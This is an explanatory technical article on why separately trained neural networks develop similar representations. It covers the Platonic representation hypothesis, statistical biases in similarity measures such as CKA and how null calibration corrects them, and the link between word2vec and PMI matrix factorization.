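# Shared Architectures, Objectives and Optimizers as Causes of Similar Representations in Learning Systems

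## Two explanations for why different networks represent things alike

Separately trained systems tend to develop similar internal encodings of the same inputs, which is called convergence. Researchers have found it among image classifiers, among language models and, more weakly, between models trained only on pictures and models trained only on text. One explanation is that the world has a structure that any good learner will find. Another is that people build these systems from similar parts and train them in similar ways. Both can be partly true, so much of the research concerns how much each contributes.

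### Networks, representations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A very small one might tell dogs from cats by shoulder height (in metres) and weight (in tens of kilograms). The two measurements enter a layer of three units. Each unit multiplies them by its own parameters, adds the results and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose the first unit computes height plus weight, the second computes four times the height minus half the weight, and the third computes height minus weight. For a dog half a metre tall that weighs 20 kilograms, the input is (0.5, 2) and the layer outputs (2.5, 1, 0). This vector is the network's representation of the dog, the internal activity that encodes the input. A final unit turns it into a probability that the animal is a dog. Large networks have thousands of units in a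 layer and often dozens of layers, each with its own representation of the input.

A network's architecture is its plan of layers and connections, which designers fix in advance. The parameters start as random numbers, and training changes them. Training needs examples (here, measured animals labeled with the right answer), an objective and an optimizer. The objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes, in this case the average error of the predicted probabilities. For a language model, it is usually the error in predicting the next word. The optimizer is the procedure that changes the parameters. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic optimizer, a computer takes a small random batch of animals, works out for each parameter which direction of change would lower the error, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats.

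A second network trained on the same animals from a different random start might represent the same dog as (0, 0.7, 3.1). Comparing that with the first network's (2.5, 1, 0) number by number is pointless, because the units of the two networks have no common order. Researchers instead compare the pattern of similarities inside each network. They check, for example, whether both networks place a wolf near the dog and a lion far from it. The AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky, in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities". Formally, a network $f$ gives each pair of inputs a similarity $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$, the inner product of their vectors. Two networks are alike to the extent that their tables of $K$ agree.

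### Two hypotheses

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It starts from the physical claim that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is tiny compared with a full description. For example, an astronomer who wants to predict a planet's path needs the mass and position of its star but can ignore nearly everything about the star's particles. Wentworth conjectures that a wide variety of minds will settle on roughly the same summaries of this kind, and that these are the concepts people already use. Because the conjecture concerns internal structure, it could be undermined by two systems that make identical predictions but have quite different internal structures. Which minds fall within the "wide variety" remains somewhat open.

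In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the related claim that neural networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and take on more tasks. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one scene, and networks trained on either are supposed to recover the statistics of the events behind both. The hypothesis claims that good networks come to resemble one another and also that what they converge on reflects the world. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because similar networks could all be wrong in the same way.

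### The original experiment

Models trained on the same data may agree because they picked up the same quirks of the dataset. Agreement between models trained on different data is better evidence of something outside the data, and agreement across types of data is better still. Huh and colleagues therefore compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models (11, by Quanta Magazine's count) came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were all vision transformers, which apply to images the architecture that most language models use. Some had learned to classify images, some to fill in hidden patches, and some to match images with captions.

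The measure was mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN). For each pair, the experimenters found the picture's ten nearest neighbours among the other pictures, according to the vision model, and the caption's ten nearest neighbours among the other captions, according to the language model. The score is the share that the two lists have in common,

$$m = \frac{1}{10}\,\lvert S_{\text{image}} \cap S_{\text{caption}} \rvert ,$$

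averaged over all pairs. They computed it for every combination of layers and kept the highest value.

Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. But the top score was only 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours in ten. Random lists would score about 0.01, so the agreement is real if the metric is reliable, though such metrics have faults that can inflate the result. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

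Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised three of the paper's four authors, objects to the choice of data. He told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain much the same information by design, whereas most of what people encounter is hard to translate from one medium to another. In a smaller test in the original paper, Huh and colleagues gave the language models longer and more detailed captions of the same images, and alignment rose. This would be expected if the common scene causes the match. It also means that the score depends on how much of the scene the captions describe.

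### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues start their explanation from the standard recipe for training, which can be written as

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{dataset}}\,[\mathcal{L}(f, x)] + \mathcal{R}(f).$$

This formula selects, from all the functions $\mathcal{F}$ that the architecture can express, the one that minimizes the average error $\mathcal{L}$ on the data plus a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ for complexity. Each proposed cause works through a different part of the formula.

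Training on many tasks constrains a network's representations through the data and the error. Each task and each example rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Next-word prediction counts as many tasks, since a model needs grammar to predict words in one sentence and geography in another.

Increasing capacity enlarges $\mathcal{F}$, the set of functions a network can represent. If a best representation exists, a small network may be unable to express it, and small networks of different designs will then learn different approximations. Bigger networks are more likely to be able to express the optimum, and so to converge on it. This argument holds only if such an optimum exists and different objectives have the same optimum or similar ones.

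The last cause is simplicity bias, a learner's tendency to arrive at simple functions among those that fit the data. A network with a billion parameters could fit its data in countless ways, most of them needlessly complicated. Designers sometimes add an explicit penalty on complexity, $\mathcal{R}$, but deep networks tend towards simple solutions even without one. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that this bias grows stronger with network size, which would leave large networks with a smaller set of likely solutions.

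Capacity and simplicity bias are properties of the learner. Only the pressure to solve many tasks depends on the world, and it does so through a dataset that somebody collected and an objective that somebody chose. The Platonic hypothesis therefore already mixes the two rival explanations. If all deep networks preferred the same simple but false picture of their data, they would converge on it without representing the world accurately. Huh and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the laws of nature are themselves simple, so that a preference for simplicity leads networks towards an accurate picture. That may well be right, but it is an extra premise that similarity scores cannot establish.

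### World structure or shared bias

World structure means regularities in the observations that exist regardless of which learner observes them. Inductive bias means anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Very different learners should still agree if world structure produces convergence, but they should agree only while they share an inductive bias if that bias produces it. *Representation biases* (2025) raises a more deflationary possibility, that the easiest features dominate every system's representations whether or not they matter most to what the system computes.

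Which explanation is right matters to people who hope that AI systems will share human concepts. If networks represent things alike because of how the world is structured, even an unfamiliar kind of AI should form concepts close to ours. If they do so because they are designed alike, a change of design could end the similarity, so the similarity among today's networks is weak evidence about future ones.

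Biologists have a similar problem whenever two species share a trait. The species may have inherited it from a common ancestor, as humans and bats inherited the bones of the forelimb, or each lineage may have evolved it separately, which is called convergent evolution. The camera eyes of squid and vertebrates are the textbook case of convergent evolution. Their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye, as Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models that develop similar representations of numbers in *Convergent Evolution*.

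Even octopus and vertebrate eyes did not evolve fully independently. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* (Yoshida and Ogura, 2011) reports that more than 60% of the gene transcripts in the octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes, and that most of the genes animals use to build eyes are older than the split between the two lineages. The two lineages evolved their eyes separately, but from shared inherited genes. Similarly, separately trained networks do not descend from one another, but their designers often gave them the same kind of layers, the same optimizer and much of the same web text.

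Biologists also disagree about what drives convergence once common ancestry is ruled out. Figueirido, Serrano and colleagues (2022), in *Body-axis organization in tetrapods*, distinguish an externalist view, on which natural selection repeatedly produces the best solution to a recurring problem, from an internalist view, on which similar forms recur because embryos can develop in only a limited number of ways. For networks, the externalist explanation is the structure of the world, and the internalist one is inductive bias. The term "convergent evolution" is compatible with either explanation. Fu and colleagues use it for similarity that comes from any shared constraint, including tokenization, the scheme for cutting text into units, which is a human design choice.

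### Where a shared bias can enter

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and count the starting values of the parameters as part of the learning rule. With those separated out, and the sensors added, there are six places where learners can come to resemble one another:

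- Sensors determine what can reach the learner at all. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.
- Data selection decides which observations count. People took the photographs and wrote the text, mostly about things that interest people.
- Architecture makes some functions easy to express and others awkward.
- Initialization, the random starting point, follows a recipe that many networks have in common even when the random numbers differ.
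- The objective decides which distinctions are worth encoding. A network that only has to tell dogs from cats has no reason to encode the colour of the sofa.
- The optimizer determines which of many equally good solutions training reaches.

Sensors and data selection affect the data rather than the learner's preferences, so they are not strictly inductive biases. They belong on the list because human choices about them can also make networks agree. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, so the field's habits could push several of these choices in the same direction.

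### Changing the learner, changing the world

Two questions organize the evidence. What happens to the representations if the learner changes and the world stays the same? And what happens if the world changes and the learner stays? Fu and colleagues asked both in one project. They held a network fixed while they removed particular kinds of structure from its training text, then held the text fixed and swapped the architecture and the optimizer. (Whether such experiments can ever fully separate world from bias is a philosophical dispute in its own right.)

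Recent studies comparing architectures disagree about whether architecture affects how similar representations are. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 64 networks of four architectural types and finds that universality, the extent to which representations recur across models, is not tied to any one type. However, all 64 had learned to classify the same image collection, so they shared an objective and a dataset. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) finds a difference between architectures in networks that predict how a simulated environment will change. Under a shared objective, the representations of models built on vision transformers became more alike, while those of the one model built on a convolutional network, an older design that scans an image with small repeated filters, remained different. In language models,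 *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that architectural family predicts alignment better than training organisation or data source, with the caveat that architecture tends to go along with particular data and tasks.

Varying the world that networks learn from is harder than it sounds. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* also compares seven networks with the same architecture and objective but different training sets, and the choice of set made little difference. But all seven sets consist of captioned images, largely from the web, so switching sets changes the sample much more than the world it comes from.

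The extreme case is to remove the data altogether. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how well two models agree on the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Untrained models, with their parameters still random, scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Models can therefore score high before they have learned anything. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics, but this does not follow from the two scores alone. The score would also have fallen if training had replaced the initial similarity with a weaker one that comes from the world.

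## How similarity scores can show convergence that is not there

Even untrained models can score high on CKA, and part of such a score can come from how the measure is calculated. The size of that part depends on the choice of measure, the width of the networks (units per layer) and the number of layers compared. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so a rise in similarity with model size could be an artifact.

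### What each measure compares

Suppose two networks process the same $n$ inputs. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the first network's vectors, with one column for each of its $d_x$ units, and let $Y$ hold the second network's vectors in $d_y$ columns. Subtract each column's average, so that every unit has mean zero. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. Its usual, linear form is

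$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. Up to a constant, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. The same number comes out if one writes each network's $n \times n$ table of similarities as a long list and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Rotating a representation, reflecting it or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction generally does not.

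mKNN is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. It depends only on which inputs those neighbours are, so any transformation that keeps them the same leaves mKNN unchanged, even if it moves whole clusters of inputs further apart.

Three other measures are common:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of units in each network that correlate best with each other, and any invertible linear transformation, including extreme stretching, leaves its result unchanged.
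- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of inputs by their distance in each network and correlates the two rankings, so only changes to the order of the distances affect it.
- Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after one has rotated and reflected one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, so it is unaffected by rotations and reflections.

CCA's tolerance of invertible linear transformations becomes a problem in wide networks. Kornblith and colleagues show that no measure with this tolerance can meaningfully compare representations when they have more dimensions than there are inputs. With that many dimensions, a linear transformation can usually map any set of points onto any other set of the same size, so all representations look equivalent.

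### Why wider networks score higher on CKA

CKA has a width problem of its own. Take two networks with nothing in common, whose units output independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any unit of the first and any unit of the second is zero. An estimate from $n$ inputs will miss zero by a little, however, with an expected squared error of $1/(n-1)$. CKA squares these errors before it adds them, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel. There are $d_x d_y$ pairs of units, and the expected total is

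$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},\qquad C=\frac{X^\top Y}{n-1}.$$

The denominator needs the same sum within each network. A network of width $d$ has $d$ variances close to 1 and about $d^2$ covariances with an expected square of about $1/n$, which makes roughly $d+d^2/n$. For two networks of equal width, then,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Unrelated networks score about 0.5 when they have as many units as there are inputs, and 0.8 when they have four times as many. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for networks of unequal widths. When both networks have $d$ units and there are $n$ inputs, it reduces to $d/(d+n+1)$, which gives practically the same scores.

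In a space with many more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. Each network's similarity table then has large numbers on its diagonal, which holds each input's similarity to itself, and small numbers everywhere else. Two such tables match almost perfectly, but only because every input is similar to itself in both networks.

Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others. The chance baseline depends on the effective number of directions, so it is lower than the width alone would suggest, but it can still be large. The picture and caption experiment of Huh and colleagues used 1,024 inputs, and the widths ranged from about a fifth of that number to eight times it. For random features with equal variance in all directions, the chance baseline would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 over that range.

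The problem also arises when two networks really have something in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) consider two representations that mix a shared random signal with independent noise in fixed proportions. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value, so a true similarity of 0.25 would eventually be measured as almost 1.

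The chance level of mKNN does not depend on width. If two unrelated networks are compared on $n$ inputs, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in the first network has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among that input's $k$ neighbours in the second. The expected score is therefore $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and a thousand inputs. Experimenters can hold $k$ fixed even when the models they compare have different widths. Width also has little effect on the chance level of RSA. In the simulations of Gröger and colleagues, its score for unrelated representations stayed near zero at every width.

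### Debiased versions of CKA

The diagonal of the similarity table causes the problem, so Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased CKA, which sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centering to match. Unrelated representations then score about zero at any width, sometimes slightly below. The researchers tested both versions by comparing two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA hardly fell when they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For correctly matched ones, it showed slight similarity with brain scans (fMRI) and none with magnetic recordings (MEG), so most of the apparent agreement did not depend on which picture people saw.

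Debiased CKA can also err in the opposite direction. An electrode array picks up only a small sample of an animal's neurons, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the usual correction then underestimates similarity. Let $\gamma$ be the effective number of dimensions in which the full population's activity varies, and $Q$ the number of recorded neurons. If both are the same for the two populations, the expected score is roughly

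$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{1+(\gamma-1)/Q}.$$

With 300 dimensions and 200 recorded neurons, two perfectly aligned populations would score about 0.4. Chun and colleagues correct for this by also leaving out the terms in which a neuron pairs with itself. The problem matters less for artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit.

Both corrections are specific to CKA. Neither accounts for what happens when researchers compare many layers and report the best match.

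### Why deeper networks score higher

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model. Huh and colleagues, like many others, compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 40 have 960 possible pairs, so even if any similarity were due to chance, the highest score would be higher than a typical one.

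A short argument limits how much better. Suppose that every chance score has mean $\mu$ and exceeds $\mu+t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ describes the spread. The probability that at least one of $M$ scores does so is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$P(\max S\ge\mu+t)\le M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The right-hand side is 1 when $t=\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$ and falls steeply beyond that point. The expected maximum is therefore at most $\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $C$ is a constant.

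This upper bound holds whether or not the layers are independent. In practice, neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the search effectively makes fewer than $M$ distinct comparisons. The bound also rises slowly, and going from 100 combinations to 10,000 raises the permitted excess by only 41%. Still, when Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with random layers, the best CKA score was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Deep networks are usually wide as well, so the search picks the maximum from scores that width has already raised.

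### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

Instead of deriving a correction for each measure, Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly from the data. Their null calibration works like this for a vision model and a language model:

1. Compute the similarity for every combination of layers and keep the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that nearly every picture is paired with the wrong one. Use the same shuffle for all layers of the language model.
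3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled pairs and keep the highest score again.
4. Do this $K$ times, usually 200 to 500, each time with a new shuffle.
5. Sort the shuffled scores together with $T_{\text{obs}}$ and find the threshold $\tau$ that marks off the top 5%. With 500 shuffles, it is the 476th of 501 values.
6. Rescale what lies above the threshold:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

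Rescaling leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged and sets any score at or below the threshold to 0. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2.

Shuffling changes the pairing but not the vectors, so width, depth and the spread of the data are the same in the real and shuffled comparisons. If the two models were unrelated, the real pairing would be just another random pairing, and its score would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. Repeating the search in step 3 is essential, because the inflation came back when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each combination of layers separately and took the maximum afterwards.

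The reasoning assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. This assumption fails when several frames come from one video, because they resemble one another more than they resemble other frames. Researchers would then have to shuffle in a way that keeps such groups intact.

### What remains of the convergence

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to the original picture and caption experiment, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

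| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (converted to a similarity) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a subset with four vision models. After calibration, the trend in the global measures, which use the similarities or distances among all inputs, largely disappears, while the trend in shared neighbours barely changes. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so the search over layers may explain much of the trend it showed before calibration.

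Similarity no longer clearly grows with ability on the global measures, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance. With linear CKA, similarity still has a correlation of 0.45 with ability, which is weaker but possibly still real evidence of convergence. The 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models, so these correlations rest on far fewer than 204 independent cases.

The main result of Huh and colleagues, a top mKNN score of 0.16, is well above chance. Assuming the inputs are roughly independent, chance scores with 1,024 inputs vary by only about 0.001, and even the highest chance score among a thousand layer combinations should stay below 0.02.

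The models' representations had similar neighbours but showed little agreement in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues measured this with a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs very near each other and is sensitive to their exact distances. Its raw scores were close to 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero, and for most pairs of models they were indistinguishable from chance. A test with videos and their descriptions gave the same contrast between CKA and mKNN, although for small video models, mKNN improved little even with more capable language models.

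On this basis, Gröger and colleagues replace the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about how things stand in relation to one another. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić, who leads the group, says that what matters is "who is near whom". She also reports that the researchers who proposed the Platonic hypothesis responded constructively.

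### Is the surviving agreement only local?

A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), disputes the word "local". mKNN compares small neighbourhoods and CKA compares the whole set, but mKNN also ignores the size of distances, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain the contrast between them.

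To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a measure that covers the whole set but ignores the size of distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all $n$ inputs, which always has $n-1$ links. They built one tree for each model and calculated the share of links that the two trees have in common. For unrelated models, the expected share is $2/n$, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

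After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally grew with model size. It also followed mKNN closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You and colleagues then made both measures stricter by giving less weight to a shared neighbour or link when the two models disagreed about its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log\tilde D_X-\log\tilde D_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right).$$

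Here $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. The parameter $\tau$ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. At $\tau=0.1$, a 10% disagreement cuts a link's weight to 0.39. At that setting, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. At $\tau=0.01$, both fell to less than 6%.

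Between the loosest and the strictest tolerance, the average rank correlation between language-model size and similarity fell from 0.74 to 0.29 for neighbours, and from 0.65 to 0.13 for tree links. This is better evidence than the drop in the scores themselves, which have to fall as the tolerance shrinks. Scaling all the scores down by the same factor would not have changed the correlations.

The two groups agree that models increasingly share relations among inputs and show little sign of convergence in exact distances. They disagree about whether the shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues see the important division as between local and global structure, while You and colleagues see it as between relations and distances.

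The minimum spanning tree is a weaker test of global structure than it may appear. Unless distances are tied, it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two models that agreed only about nearest neighbours would therefore share many tree links, which may also be why the tree score follows mKNN so closely. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not be long and that the tree does not capture the full global geometry. A more decisive test would count only the links that bridge separate clusters. The convergence in relations is well supported, but how far it reaches across the whole set remains uncertain until someone runs that test.

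### Similarity that calibration cannot explain

A similarity score can be well above chance and still be weak evidence about what networks have learned. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will usually produce similar activity in the first layers of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this effect in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using the first layer of an image classifier. They made two scrambled copies of the classifier by adding different random noise to every parameter, and CKA between the copies was 0.99. CKA was only 0.95 between the intact classifier and a version trained further on similar images, although these two should have more in common.

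Their remedy is to measure how similar the inputs are to begin with. If $K^0$ is the table of similarities between the raw images and $K$ the table for a layer, they compute

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0,$$

choosing $\hat\alpha$ so that $K^0$ accounts for as much of $K$ as it can. Comparing the remainders gave 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the order one would expect. That demonstration used just 20 images, far fewer than the layer has units, so width probably inflated the raw scores as well. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues tried to tell 50 pairs of trained networks from randomized ones. At the fourth of eight stages of the network, the adjusted measure identified every pair, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how they had randomized the networks. In the last stages neither measure worked.

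Null calibration does not remove similarity that comes from the input. Shuffling breaks every link, including the one between a picture and its pixels, so two networks that merely pass on the similarities in their input will score far above the shuffled level. Subtracting the input similarities may also remove some of what networks learn about the world, where that follows the same pattern as the pixels.

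It might seem that networks which compute the same thing must at least represent it alike. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that this is false for two-layer linear networks, which multiply an input $x$ by one matrix and then another to get the output $W_2W_1x$. The representation is the intermediate result, $h=W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1.$$

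Replacing the two matrices with those in brackets keeps every output the same but changes the representation from $h$ to $Qh$. Since $Q$ can stretch and skew the space, the similarities between inputs can change almost arbitrarily. Braun and colleagues arranged one network's representations into the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs. They did much the same with a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits, and it still classified every training image the same way. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ gives a different function with identical representations.

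Trained networks often do develop representations that reflect their task, so something must favour those solutions over the others. Braun and colleagues tested several candidates mathematically. Good performance on new data does not single them out, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the parameters does. Small random changes to $W_1$ and $W_2$ increase the expected error by an amount that grows with

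$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where $X$ here holds the inputs as columns. Among all networks that solve the task equally well, those with the smallest value of this sum have the same table of similarities, which the training data determine completely. In other words, the data fix the representation only once the learner has a preference for robust solutions, and Braun and colleagues describe that preference as an inductive bias. The proof covers linear networks, though their experiments with nonlinear ones found a similar sensitivity to parameter noise.

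Even agreement that depends entirely on the training data can require a bias in the learner. A calibrated score cannot reveal such a bias, because shuffling the pairs destroys the similarity regardless of its cause. Shared training text, a shared architecture and the structure of the world can all raise a score above the level obtained with shuffled pairs.

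## Word embeddings and shared co-occurrence counts

A word embedding gives every word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Large language models are more complicated because they compute a new vector for a word each time it appears. For embeddings, researchers can calculate which representation training should produce and which property of the text it comes from. One family of embedding methods counts words and another trains a small network, but both approximate nearly the same table of numbers.

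### Counting words

The older family follows the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. A program goes through a large body of text, called a corpus, and counts how often each context word $c$ occurs within a few places of each word $w$. It stores the counts in a co-occurrence table, which has a row for each word and a column for each context word. Each time $c$ occurs near $w$, the program adds one to the cell in row $w$ and column $c$.

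Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, because "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)}=\log\frac{n_{wc}}{r_{wc}},\qquad r_{wc}=\frac{n_w\,n_c}{N}.$$

Here $n_{wc}$ is the number of times the pair occurs, $n_w$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of pairs with word $w$ and with context $c$, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, of which 1,000 have "ski" as the word and 5,000 have "December" as the context. By chance, the two would occur together 5 times. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. If "August" is just as common as "December" but occurs with "ski" only once, their PMI is $\log(1/5)$, or about −1.6.

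Most pairs of words never occur together, so their PMI is minus infinity. A common remedy, positive PMI, replaces every negative value with zero.

Each row of the table already represents a word, but with a very long vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) can shorten these rows. It factors the table into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each. Keeping only the $d$ strongest directions gives the closest approximation to the table, in squared error, that is possible with vectors of $d$ numbers. The rows of $U_d\Sigma_d$ then serve as word vectors.

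### Predicting words

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced the best-known neural method, word2vec, in 2013. Its most popular version, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word a vector $\vec w$ and each context word a vector $\vec c$, both random at first. For every real pair in the text, the program makes $k$ fake pairs by drawing random context words according to their frequency. The model computes the probability that a pair is real as

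$$\sigma(\vec w\cdot\vec c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\vec w\cdot\vec c}},$$

and SGD adjusts the vectors to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for fake ones. (An objective of this kind, which trains a model to tell real pairs from fake ones, is called contrastive.)

GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues introduced in 2014, lies somewhere between the two families. It trains its vectors step by step, as word2vec does, but on the finished table of counts. The aim is to satisfy

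$$\vec w\cdot\vec c+b_w+b_c=\log n_{wc}$$

as closely as possible, with more weight on frequent pairs. The numbers $b_w$ and $b_c$ are adjustable offsets, one for each word and each context.

### Why both families approximate the same table

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where word2vec's training leads. A given pair occurs $n_{wc}$ times as a real pair and, on average, $k\,r_{wc}$ times as a fake one. With $x=\vec w\cdot\vec c$, it contributes

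$$\ell(x)=n_{wc}\log\sigma(x)+k\,r_{wc}\log\sigma(-x)$$

to the objective, which training maximizes. The derivative is $n_{wc}\,\sigma(-x)-k\,r_{wc}\,\sigma(x)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(-x)}=\frac{n_{wc}}{k\,r_{wc}}.$$

The left-hand side is equal to $e^x$, so taking logarithms yields

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\log\frac{n_{wc}}{r_{wc}}-\log k=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k.$$

In the example, "ski" and "December" form 40 real pairs and, with $k=5$, about 25 fake ones, so the best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is 40/65, or 0.62. This corresponds to $x=\log 1.6=0.47$, which equals the PMI of 2.08 minus $\log 5$.

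Word2vec factors the PMI table, shifted by a constant, without building it. GloVe does nearly the same. If its offsets equaled $\log n_w$ and $\log n_c$, the dot products of its word and context vectors would be $\mathrm{PMI}-\log N$. In practice, GloVe learns the offsets and ignores pairs that never occur, so the match is only approximate.

The derivation assumes that each product $\vec w\cdot\vec c$ can take its optimal value independently of the others, which is generally possible only if the vectors have about as many dimensions as there are words. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors with at most 1,000 dimensions, so some products could not reach their optimal values. SVD gives equal weight to errors in all cells of the matrix, whereas word2vec gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than on rare ones.

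The two methods share a target but approximate it differently, and this affects their results. With 1,000 dimensions and one fake pair for each real one, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec ended about 7% away from the optimum of its own objective, and SVD about 24%. With 15 fake pairs, the figures were 6% and 265%. SVD still matched human judgments of word similarity slightly better than word2vec did. It did much worse on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", where its best version solved 45% and word2vec's best solved 63%.

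### How much came from the settings

A large comparison by Marco Baroni and colleagues in 2014 found that neural embeddings consistently did better than count-based ones, which is surprising if the two families have nearly the same target. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, traced much of this advantage to hyperparameters, which people set before training.

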